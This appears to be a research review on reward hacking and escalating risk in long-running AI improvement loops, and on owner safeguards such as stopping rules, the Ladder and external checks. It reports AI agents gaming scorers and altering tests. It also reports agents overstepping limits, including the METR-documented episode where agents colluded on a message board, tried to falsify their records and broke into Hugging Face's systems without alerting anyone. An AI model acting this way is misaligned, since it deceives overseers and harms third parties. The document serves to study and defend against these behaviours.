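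METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that looked for outside help, and so found other agents, usually had impossible tasks. The main message board began on the evening of July 8, when one such agent asked for ideas.

In the first hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions, although the agents had no permission to work together. By July 10, most were about deceiving the scorer. On July 11, agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and by that afternoon about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack. Activity fell on July 12, when many of the runs ended at once for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

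Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data without breaking into anything, which would have earned full marks. They kept searching because they had read the paper about the benchmark and thought the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, which OpenAI hadn't set it up to do. They looked for ways to falsify their records and learn how the scorer worked, and hoped that Hugging Face held useful information. METR found that among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.

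Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back or limited what they did. None tried to alert a person. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Over three days, the board as a whole moved from honest work to deception and then to harm. This resembles a large-scale version of the escalation feared in long runs, but it doesn't describe the course of a typical agent. According to METR, the agent that founded the board was exploring a way to cheat about seven hours before it posted its request for help. By the time it posted, it had decided that its task was impossible. In that run, at least, the agent started looking for a way to cheat before it gave up on doing the task honestly.

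### Imitation, persistence and who gathered

The agents' own failures are only one possible explanation for the spread of the attack. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined quickly once it began. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined very quickly, which suggests imitation. A newly arrived agent doesn't need a long history of failure to join if hundreds of others are already at work and offering it a role.

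Many agents also worked for the group to their own detriment. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others, and coordinators pressed agents that were running low on budget to volunteer. An agent trying only to maximize its own score would have had little reason to agree. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings, which may have led them to treat requests from other agents as instructions.

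The model may also have mattered. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence could make an agent search for longer and accept stranger ways of succeeding. However, the 95% doesn't show that the persistent model was more likely to join, because METR's account doesn't give each model's share of all the agents OpenAI launched.

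The behaviour began before that week's failures. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and in late June one gained administrator access to the system that later hosted the main board. They may have carried the habit over from training.

METR's transcripts cover only agents that reached the board, and impossible tasks led agents there, so the 700 in 1,200 is not the rate at which stuck agents attack other people's computers. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and a third of them, about 6,700, had impossible tasks. Even if every board user had an impossible task, fewer than one in five of those 6,700 would have used the board. The rest may have given up, run out of budget or cheated alone. METR also had to rely heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, so its counts of motives are rough.

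### How a plateau differs from an impossible task

Honest work could never succeed in the checklist experiment, *ImpossibleBench*, *PropensityBench* or the broken ExploitGym tasks. The rate of genuine gains, $g$ in the formula $x/(g+x)$, was zero from the first attempt, so every success was a hack. These cases show that many agents will cheat in that position, often quickly, but not that $x$, the rate of hacks, rises gradually as genuine gains become scarce.

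An agent on an ordinary plateau is in a better position than one given an impossible task, because it can leave its working program unchanged and truthfully report that it found no further gain. An equally honest report on an impossible task looks like failure.

In one variation of *ImpossibleBench*, agents could end a task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

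The behaviour of loops on real plateaus is consistent with this. Claude stopped and waited for instructions in the nanoGPT speedrun, and Google's recommendation loop mostly wasted effort. However, neither loop's logs include counts of attempted hacks.

An owner can accidentally leave an agent no honest way to stop. If the owner tells it never to stop, or to continue until the score reaches a target it can't reach, the task becomes impossible once progress stalls. Recording every unchanged program as a failure and showing the agent the growing list may have a similar but milder effect.

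To test this, an experimenter could start many copies of a loop from the same plateau, with the same history and the same number of rounds. Half of the agents would be allowed to report that they found nothing, and the other half would have to produce an improvement. The experimenter could then count the hacks agents attempt in each round, including those the loop rejects, to see whether requiring progress affects how often agents attempt hacks and whether the rate rises with further failures.

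## Measured trends in coding and research agents

The studies closest to this experiment score an agent's work both on tests it can see and on tests it can't, and compare the two scores as the work goes on. Some found more reward hacking in longer runs, while others found less or no change. They also define "longer" differently, as more steps in a run, a larger program, more generations of a self-improving agent, or more training.

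### From 10 steps to 100

Zhao and colleagues, who built SpecBench, found the steepest rise in an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026 workshop). Misleading speed-ups rose from 26.4% of tasks at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

Three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on two kinds of task for 100 steps at a time. In 43 "speed" tasks, the agent optimized the GPU programs described earlier, and the hidden measure was the speed of a full training job. The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems on topics such as scheduling and packing. In these tasks, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden measure was its score on the full set.

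Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the visible measure improved and the hidden one didn't. By this definition, 73.8% of the speed results and 46.8% of the contest results were reward hacking.

The definition does not depend on how the program got its score. Some exploits are plainly tricks, such as switching off the calculations a model needs in order to learn. But suppose an agent correctly doubles the speed of an operation that takes 1% of training time. Training becomes 0.5% faster, which ordinary variation in timing can easily hide, so this legitimate improvement may count as a hack. On the contest problems, a hack is overfitting to a few test cases.

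Some of the rise could come from having more tries. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the speed tasks showed a visible gain by step 10 and 88% by step 100. About two-thirds of the visible gains would then be hollow at both points. This would be accumulation, because longer search would have produced more gains without changing the share that were hollow.

It's also unclear what the rising figures measure. Zhao and colleagues describe them in one place as the share of hacked tasks, and in another as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one. Their overall hacking rate of 73.8% is well above the 57.8% at step 100, so the trend and the overall rate probably use different measures.

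How often a model hacked did not reliably indicate how misleading its scores were. On the speed tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate, at 70.5%, but the largest average gap between visible and real improvement, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 84%, and the smallest gap.

### Asking the agent to check itself

The workshop study also tested whether agents could catch their own hacks. At certain points in a run, the researchers showed the model its history, including code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the model thought so, its later prompts included the warning. The scoring stayed the same. These are the shares of results that counted as hacks, averaged over the three models:

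| When the agent reviewed its run | Speed tasks | Contest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, for no obvious reason. The drop is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the speed tasks, but the same reviews had no effect on the contest tasks. Reviewing every new best score gave the best result on one set of tasks and the worst on the other. An owner can't rely on this kind of self-criticism without testing it on their own task.

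### More steps on larger programs

In SpecBench itself, Zhao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with a gap. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ the share of held-out ones, then

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}} .$$

The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The written specification already requires the combinations to work. The study covered about 2,000 runs of Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode on 30 tasks.

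Nearly all the agents learned to pass almost every visible test, but the gap didn't close with more steps. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and clearly grew later in the run. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often widened.

The gap between visible and held-out test results can widen even as a program gets better. If a program goes from passing 40% of the visible tests and 30% of the held-out ones to passing 90% and 60%, the gap triples, but the program now does twice as much of what the owner wanted. The three-day carbon-forecasting run described earlier was worse because its held-out result deteriorated.

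The typical gap grew late in the run under both AIDE's tree search and the single chain. The chain doesn't use scores to choose between versions, so selection can't explain the growth there. Either the agent's later edits were different or its narrow, test-by-test fixes accumulated. The gap stayed flatter under autoresearch, which keeps the best-scoring version. Autoresearch probably stops changing a program once it passes every visible test, because no later version can score higher, while the single chain keeps editing.

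No strategy was best for every agent. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. Codex's gap was largest under autoresearch, and OpenCode's was largest under AIDE. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of strategy.

Program size had a much clearer effect than the number of steps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

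This result is about large tasks, not long runs, and the large tasks also had far fewer tests for their size. Small and large tasks both had a little over 50 visible tests on average, or one test per 100 lines of reference code for small programs and one per 840 lines for large ones.

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that could already do the work but lacked the signal, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to implement.

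### Cheating or honest failure?

The clearest case of cheating in SpecBench is a lookup table that AIDE chose over a real compiler. Codex built the table by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and storing the outputs. AIDE's choice was a selection effect, because the better program already existed but the worse one scored higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database built this way passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out results than stronger ones, which suggests the gaps came more from lack of skill than from deliberate exploitation.

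Zhao and colleagues' comparison shows that a gap between visible and held-out scores can appear even when nobody has gamed the visible tests. They tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers had used a different set of more than 900 test programs and never optimized it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against the other test set, but it seems more natural to call it a missing feature that nobody had tested.

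Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, checked how well held-out tests identify cheating. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 145 hard but clearly specified programming problems, then combined automated checks with human review. Across the three agents, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Only two of these were reward hacks; four were honest attempts with a mistake, and three were heuristics that didn't solve the whole problem. The held-out tests also missed three heuristics from Claude Code and a run in which Gemini had altered the test files.

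These problems were much smaller than SpecBench's, and the models are now old, so the proportions may not carry over. But a rising gap is evidence that the visible score is becoming less trustworthy. Telling whether the agent has cheated requires reading the code.

### Fewer hacks in later generations

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports the clearest fall in hacking. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs using a visible score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the rewrite only if the research agent's programs do better on hidden data. The run lasted eight days.

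The researchers then tested three versions of the research agent on speed tasks that were not used in the selection. They used each optimized program to train a language or image model, which gave 38 combinations of program and model. The original agent hacked on 55% of them, the version from step 47 on 39%, and the version from step 85 on 32%. Weco AI's human-designed agent hacked on 39%.

In whole numbers, that is a fall from 21 combinations to 12, and the final agent did better than the human-designed one on only three. The fall is encouraging, but the exact percentages are uncertain because some combinations share the same program, so they aren't fully independent, and the results come from one of three complete runs of the system.

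The definition of hacking differed from the one in the workshop study. A program counted as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. An agent that writes more reliable programs would therefore appear to hack less, even if it were no more honest.

The fall in hacking across versions of the research agent is consistent with the workshop study's rise from step 10 to step 100. Every version had 20 steps per task, so the results compare generations of the agent rather than early and late steps of a run. The final version could hack less at step 20 than its ancestor and still hack more at step 100 than at step 10.

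Selection on hidden data may have contributed. Across three runs of the outer loop, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score. A loop that used only the visible score might have kept them, though noise probably explains some of these cases.

The final agent also had a standing instruction to prefer robust solutions because hidden data would decide the score. Its prompts contained a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which might matter if a long record of failures encourages cheating. The researchers didn't test which rewrites caused the fall.

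One rewrite repaired a scoring script that abandoned every test case if one failed. The fix was apparently harmless, and the researchers present it as the opposite of exploitation. It also shows that the outer loop's edits could affect how the scoring worked, which is the kind of access premise 5 is about.

Weco AI, which sells research agents of this type, produced the workshop study, SpecBench and the AIDE² paper, so both the rise and the fall come from its own measurements. The company has an interest in showing that its self-improving agents behave well, although it also published the most worrying figures.

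### Hacking during training

Reinforcement learning also raises a score in a loop, but it changes the model's weights instead of a program. In one study, doubling the length of training led to little change in reward hacking.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model could get full marks without solving a problem by redefining the function that ran the tests. It learned to do this in all ten unmonitored runs on a hard set of problems, where it could solve 20% at the start, and in six of ten runs on an easier set, where it could solve 49%. When the researchers extended training on the easier set from 400 steps to 800, they saw only minor differences in hacking.

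If the chance of learning the trick had stayed constant, two or three of the four remaining runs should have learned it in the second 400 steps. This suggests that the risk per step fell, perhaps because the model was getting enough reward without the trick. The difference between the two sets of problems still supports premise 3, since hacking was more common on the set where the model rarely succeeded without it.

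In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code that reproduces a chart from its image. Their reward compared the text, layout, style and colours of the original and reproduced charts. During training, this reward and a separate visual score rose together. When they used a language model's opinion as the reward instead, reward hacking appeared quickly, with the reward rising almost to its maximum while the visual score stayed low. Whether hacking appeared therefore depended on the quality of the reward.

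*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also found that how often models cheat depends on the tasks used in training. It trained two models on ordinary coding tasks, then tested them on the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. On the tasks based on SWE-bench, both models cheated less than before training. On those based on LiveCodeBench, one model's rate stayed at 0.5% and the other's rose to 6.4%. After training on tasks designed to be easy to hack, the models' rates on the LiveCodeBench tasks were 52% and 13%.

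*SimHack* (2026) found, less reassuringly, that hacking can start earlier in training if the model makes more attempts at each problem, as expected if each attempt is another chance to find an exploit. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The proposed explanation is that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct solutions are rarer and compete less with hacks. An improvement loop is in a similar position once it has used up its easy gains and mostly hard problems remain.

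In all these studies, training made a rewarded hack more likely in future attempts, which is proposal drift with a known cause.

### Damage from repeated edits

A speed-up that isn't real wastes computing time but rarely harms anyone. Other studies have looked at damage that matters more to the code's users.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures how code deteriorates when an agent has to keep building on its own work. None of the agents tested solved any of its 36 problems completely, and the best passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. As the agents continued, redundant code accumulated and complexity became concentrated in a few places. Both happened faster than in a sample of Python projects written by people. With better instructions, the agents started with cleaner code, but it still deteriorated. Such deterioration makes a program harder to maintain and review, though not necessarily more dangerous.

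*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives each agent a language model, a powerful processor, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test questions or substituting a different model. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), the best agent achieved a 23% improvement, but some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a model already trained to follow instructions. A language model checks for such violations, and a cheating agent gets only the original model's score. These results show that agents cheat within a ten-hour run, but not whether they cheat more often as the run goes on.

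In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o to improve each of ten secure C and Java programs ten times in a row. They used four kinds of request: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

Shukla and colleagues' averages suggest that vulnerabilities appeared more slowly in later rounds, although the researchers conclude that they appeared faster. The programs started with no vulnerabilities. If "first rounds" means rounds 1 and 2, the model added about 1.4 per round at first, then about 0.7, and finally about 0.4, net of fixes. The total still grew because old flaws stayed in the code while the model added new ones.

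The experiment also did not score or select versions. Each version became the starting point for the next, so the experiment measured the effect of repeated editing alone. A loop that kept only improvements might do better or worse, depending on whether its score included security.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian et al., 2026) examined 96 sequences of ten edits by GPT-4o and found that 43.7% left the code with more vulnerabilities than it had at the start. When the researchers added a scanner for known types of flaw and rejected edits that introduced any, the share of sequences with damage the scanner missed, such as a deleted validation step, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. As with Ofria's digital organisms, filtering out detectable problems can increase the number that go undetected.

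None of these studies publishes a harm rating for every proposal in the order the agent made them. Shukla and colleagues come closest. They rated the severity of each vulnerability, but they break down the ratings by type of request, not by round. They report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, but they do not give the counts needed to tell whether the average flaw was becoming more severe.

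The type of request affected the severity of the vulnerabilities. When the researchers asked for faster code, 30% of the vulnerabilities were critical, compared with 18% when they asked for new features. In the first round of one sequence aimed at speed, GPT-4o removed a check that kept the program within its allotted memory.

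## What keeps risk from rising in a long run

The owner can intervene at each premise in the argument that risk rises. The owner can end a run that has stopped making progress, clear the agent's record of failures, make the score harder to exploit, or put the checks out of the agent's reach. All of these measures have drawbacks, and most address only one or two of the premises.

### When to stop

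According to premise 2, the loop keeps proposing changes after real improvements have become rare. Stopping the loop prevents this and also limits accumulation, since a run that ends at round 100 can't do damage in later rounds.

A simple rule is to stop when the expected gain from the next 50 proposals is smaller than the noise in the score. Suppose six of the last 50 proposals raised the score, by an average of 0.002 each when the owner reran them. The next 50 should then add about 0.012. If changing the random seed can move the score by 0.005, as it did in The New Guard's autoresearch run, it makes sense to continue. If only one proposal in 50 succeeds, and adds 0.001, the owner should stop. Rerunning the successes is essential because some of them will have been luck.

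The rule doesn't stop every slow run. In the late rounds of the AutoSOTA logs, 43% of proposals succeeded, and each success gained 0.3% on average. If those gains were real, another 50 proposals would add about 6%.

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, developed a formal test for loops that improve an agent's written instructions. It compares the current version with each proposal on every validation task. A running total starts at 1, and for each task the test multiplies it by

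$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X),$$

where $X$ is 1 if the proposal fixed the task, −1 if it broke the task and 0 if nothing changed. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth having, which they set at 0.01, and $\lambda$ controls how fast evidence builds up. With $\lambda = 0.4$, one of the values they tried, a proposal that changes nothing on 200 tasks multiplies the total by 2.2. The alarm goes off at 20, so four such rounds in a row are enough. The test also starts a new total in every round, so that early successes don't delay the alarm. It then returns the version from just before the start of the highest total.

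On a question-answering benchmark, the test stopped the run at round 4 of 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version got 82.4% of unseen questions right, compared with 82.0% for the full run, and the shorter run used 92% fewer tokens. On a spreadsheet benchmark, where gains arrived as late as round 11, the test never stopped the run. On a mathematics benchmark, it stopped the run at round 8. In round 16 of the full run, the loop accepted an instruction to answer "A" without any reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was so often correct. The test could not detect this hack, and the shorter run avoided it only because progress had already stopped.

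The test guarantees an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, which is far too few for a run of 700, although the owner can raise the threshold. It also measures the average proposal, including those the loop rejects. With the settings above, a single proposal that breaks ten tasks and fixes none would set off the alarm. This makes the test a poor fit for autoresearch, where most proposals fail and a few successes make up for the rest.

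### Gains that come late

The main objection to stopping is that a large improvement may come soon. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) found a median of only seven breakthroughs per run over 100 generations of evolutionary search, most of them early. Even if every generation had the same 7% chance of a breakthrough, a rule that stopped after two generations without one would nearly always stop too soon. A rule that waited for 50 would stop too soon in about 3% of cases, but it would also run for 50 generations on every real plateau.

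The evidence on long runs is mixed. *EVIL* (2026) extended a search for prediction algorithms from 100 iterations to 800. The final program had grown to about 400 lines but was barely better on the validation data and no better on the test data. In *EvoFlux* (2026), by contrast, the best score doubled over 14 generations and was still rising at the end.

A plateau may also come from the search method rather than the problem. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an autoresearch-style loop that spent its last 500 or so experiments on small adjustments and ended at a score of about 0.956, where lower is better. In the same setting, a method that added a statistical model of which experiments were worth trying reached 0.934. An owner who stops at a plateau therefore gives up some gains, and changing the search method may be better than stopping or continuing with the same one.

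One compromise is to let the loop continue but require more evidence before it keeps a change. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that accepted any change that didn't lower accuracy on 100 held-out questions. In one run, the loop measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 percentage points from five successive changes to the prompt. The last change fixed seven answers and broke six, and the run ended only one point above where it began. Repeated measurements varied by 2 to 4 points, so a threshold of 4 would have rejected the first change and the last two. However, a strict threshold can also reject many small gains that would have added up. Nakajima proposes a stricter threshold but has not tested it.

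### Starting again

Resetting the agent works against the effect described in premise 4, that repeated failure makes an agent more willing to cheat. The owner keeps the best version of the work and gives it to a fresh copy of the agent. If reading about past failures contributes to cheating, resetting should help, though no experiment has yet tested it on a long plateau.

Resets can also improve the search. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) used a language model to speed up programs and found that the model often stopped too early, after one big success or several failures. The researchers sometimes told it to continue, and they also restarted the whole conversation several times. Restarting seems better for an owner worried about cheating, because telling an agent to continue takes away its honest way to stop.

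After a reset, the new agent may repeat old mistakes. Giving it a short list of similar past attempts, as Ji and Ding did, should help prevent this.

### The Ladder

Premise 3 says that a growing share of score-raising changes exploit gaps in the score. One such gap comes from using the same held-out data again and again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a scoring method for machine-learning competitions that reveals very little about the data:

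1. An entrant submits a model, and the Ladder measures its error on the held-out data.
2. If the error beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed margin $\eta$, the Ladder reports the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise it reports the previous best again.

With a margin of 0.05, the reported error can improve only about 20 times, however many models the entrant submits. From most submissions, the entrant therefore learns only that the model wasn't clearly better. The Ladder sets no limit on the number of submissions $k$. With $n$ held-out examples, its worst-case error grows roughly like $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

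Under Blum and Hardt's theorem, about 50,000 examples are enough for the owner to be 95% sure that the reported best is within ten percentage points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, and about 81,000 are enough after a million. In practice the Ladder does much better than this worst case. Blum and Hardt tested it with 4,000 examples against an attack that combines random guesses, and its scores stayed close to the truth while those of an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, so it made little difference to honest entrants.

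Bertran and colleagues tried an even stricter version on AI research agents, telling them only whether each new model beat the best so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the method guarantees that the first model's measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7.

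Running many agents at once weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. If a hundred agents each have their own best score and can share what they learn, the Ladder could need a hundred times as much data. The owner can avoid this by having all the agents share one best score.

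### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects only the best score so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a method called Thresholdout that answers questions about any model:

1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
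3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Questions that do not overfit therefore use almost none of the budget. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples $n$, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than $n^2$.

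These growth rates leave out very large constants. The theorem requires about 17 million held-out examples to give the owner 1,000 answers within ten points of the truth, with a budget of ten overfitted models. An owner who only needs to know which version is best should probably use the Ladder.

Both methods assume that the agent can't read the held-out answers. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the true one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To catch this, they had one agent summarize the winning method in a few dozen tokens and a fresh agent try to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. The fresh agent can reproduce the result if the method is general, but not if the program was fitted to particular answers. The test caught all of the exploiting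 checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It requires at least one more complete training run for each version tested.

Neither method helps if the held-out data is too similar to the data the loop already uses. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran loops that optimized programs for graphics processors, then tested each final program once on a configuration the loop had never measured. Of 53 programs that had become faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on the new one. Nine of these contained special handling for the measured configurations, which in one program appeared in round 4. More test data from the measured configurations would not have exposed these failures.

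The hidden configuration also has to be kept secret from the loop. Three of Gallego's task descriptions revealed it by mistake, and four of the winning programs contained code written specially for it. That code disappeared when Gallego removed the information and ran the loops again. In one case, the first winning program had been 2.3 times as fast as the original on the hidden configuration, and the rerun produced one that was slower than the original.

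### Attacking the checker first

An owner can also look for gaps in a checker before the loop finds them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that 323 of the tasks (16%) were vulnerable to cheating. They then built a loop with three agents. A "hacker" tries to pass the checker without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the checker to block the successful attack, and a "solver" confirms that an honest solution still passes. The hacker can read the checker's code, and fixers can share repairs between tasks.

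They ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, new attacks | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, new attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench was easier to protect than Terminal Bench because all its tasks share one checker, so a repair for one task protects the rest. Terminal Bench covers many kinds of work, and some of its tasks can't have a reliable automatic check. For example, one task requires secure deletion of a file, which the checker can't distinguish from ordinary deletion.

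The last row of the table shows that honest solutions became less likely to pass. In a loop, this would lower $g$, the rate of genuine gains that the loop keeps, as well as the rate of hacks. The problem was worse on KernelBench, where the researchers replaced the solver agent with a single reference solution to save computing time. The final checker blocked every attack but also rejected every honest attempt by the test models. After the researchers relaxed two of its defences, it accepted at least 92% of honest attempts and still blocked all the attacks.

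The hardening process is itself an improvement loop, and the checker didn't improve steadily. With the same two defences relaxed, the checker from iteration 2 let through 2% of Gemini's new attacks, and the one from iteration 5 let through 61%. The latest version may not be the safest, so an owner who hardens a checker this way should test each one.

### Checks and permissions outside the loop

Under premise 5, some kept changes weaken the checks on later ones. The most direct protection is to store the checks where the agent can't edit them. Atinafu and Cohen did this, which made their runs slower.

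*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system that combines several such protections. An agent uses a software product as a customer would, reports what breaks, fixes it and tests the result. After each fix, the agent writes exact instructions for checking that the feature works. A second agent that has seen none of the code follows them in a separate copy of the project, and the system then checks that this agent hasn't changed any product files. Roy uses a weak model as the second agent because a strong one might work around unclear instructions. To show why this separate check matters, Roy describes a feature that passed 38 tests written by the agent that built it but failed every job that a user submitted.

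The Kitchen Loop also has five gates that can warn the owner or interrupt the run:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The main tests fail in three iterations in a row | Pause |
| An obviously bad test input gets through | Warn the owner |
| A quality measure falls three times in a row | Warn the owner |
| More than ten changes are waiting for approval | Start no new work until fewer than five remain |
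| Ten iterations in a row produce nothing | Stop making changes and alert the owner |

The last gate gives a loop on a plateau a legitimate way to stop. In one of Roy's two projects, all the remaining work from iteration 112 onward depended on code the loop couldn't change. The gate triggered 11 times over the next 16 iterations. After people resolved the outside problem, the loop resumed immediately and produced 14 changes in one batch.

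Roy reports more than 1,094 accepted changes over at least 285 iterations with no regressions, meaning that the project's own tests found none. There may still be faults that those tests can't detect. Even for detectable faults, zero in 1,094 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3% per change. The figures come from the system's developer, and there was no comparison run without the gates.

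Strict review of every change would be slow, so the strictness should depend on how much a change can affect. An edit to the training script might need only the usual score. A change that adds a package or contacts an outside system could also need approval from a second agent, and one that touches permissions, tests or the agent's own instructions could need approval from a person. If a run keeps 20 of 700 proposals and two of those 20 need a person's approval, the person has two changes to read. The system should set the level of review based on the files and permissions involved, because an agent's own description can mislead. Like the rules against suspicious edits in program repair, these levels would miss harm from a combination of changes that each look harmless.

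### Testing only what is probably safe

Most of these protections act after the loop has run a proposal, which is too late if running it can do harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a search method for such cases. One application was choosing settings for electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient.

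SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the owner knows to be safe. It builds a statistical model of how safety varies with the settings, including a margin of uncertainty, and assumes a limit on how quickly safety can change. For example, if a tested setting's safety is at least 0.6 units above the danger level, and safety can fall by at most 2 units per unit of change in the setting, then every setting within 0.3 of the tested one must be safe. SafeOpt tests only settings in the safe region, choosing those that might be the best or might let it extend the region.

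If the assumptions hold, the owner can choose the probability, such as 95%, that every test in the run is safe. The guarantee covers the whole run, so the risk doesn't accumulate as it does with a fixed chance of harm at each step. However, SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better setting on the other side.

SafeOpt suits numerical settings such as a dose, a speed or a memory limit. It is much harder to apply to code, where changing one character can disable a security check. The safety of one version of a program is therefore weak evidence that a version one edit away is also safe.

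### What no automatic check can guarantee

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else for all possible programs if it must always finish with an answer.

The proof uses a program designed to contradict the check. Call a program "good" if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and suppose the current program is bad. The new program runs the check on its own code. If the check accepts the new program, the program outputs 0, so the check has accepted a bad program. If the check rejects it, the program outputs 1, so the check has missed a good one. A standard theorem in computer science guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.

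Adding randomness to the check doesn't remove the problem. Keeping the check secret may stop an agent from writing such a program, but the program still exists, so the general guarantee fails.

The guarantee holds again if the owner limits how long each program may run during evaluation, how many proposals the check covers, and how long the loop may take to produce each one. The check can then try every proposal. The contradictory program no longer works because it would have to run the whole check, which takes longer than the program's own time limit.

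However, the guarantee then covers only the time-limited score. The earlier loop that made a program faster on one task while breaking another satisfies all three limits, and its score rises every round even as the program gets worse. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-evaluating the work with a larger time budget, which would reveal that loss. For autoresearch, this could mean training the current version for several hours after every 50 or 100 experiments.

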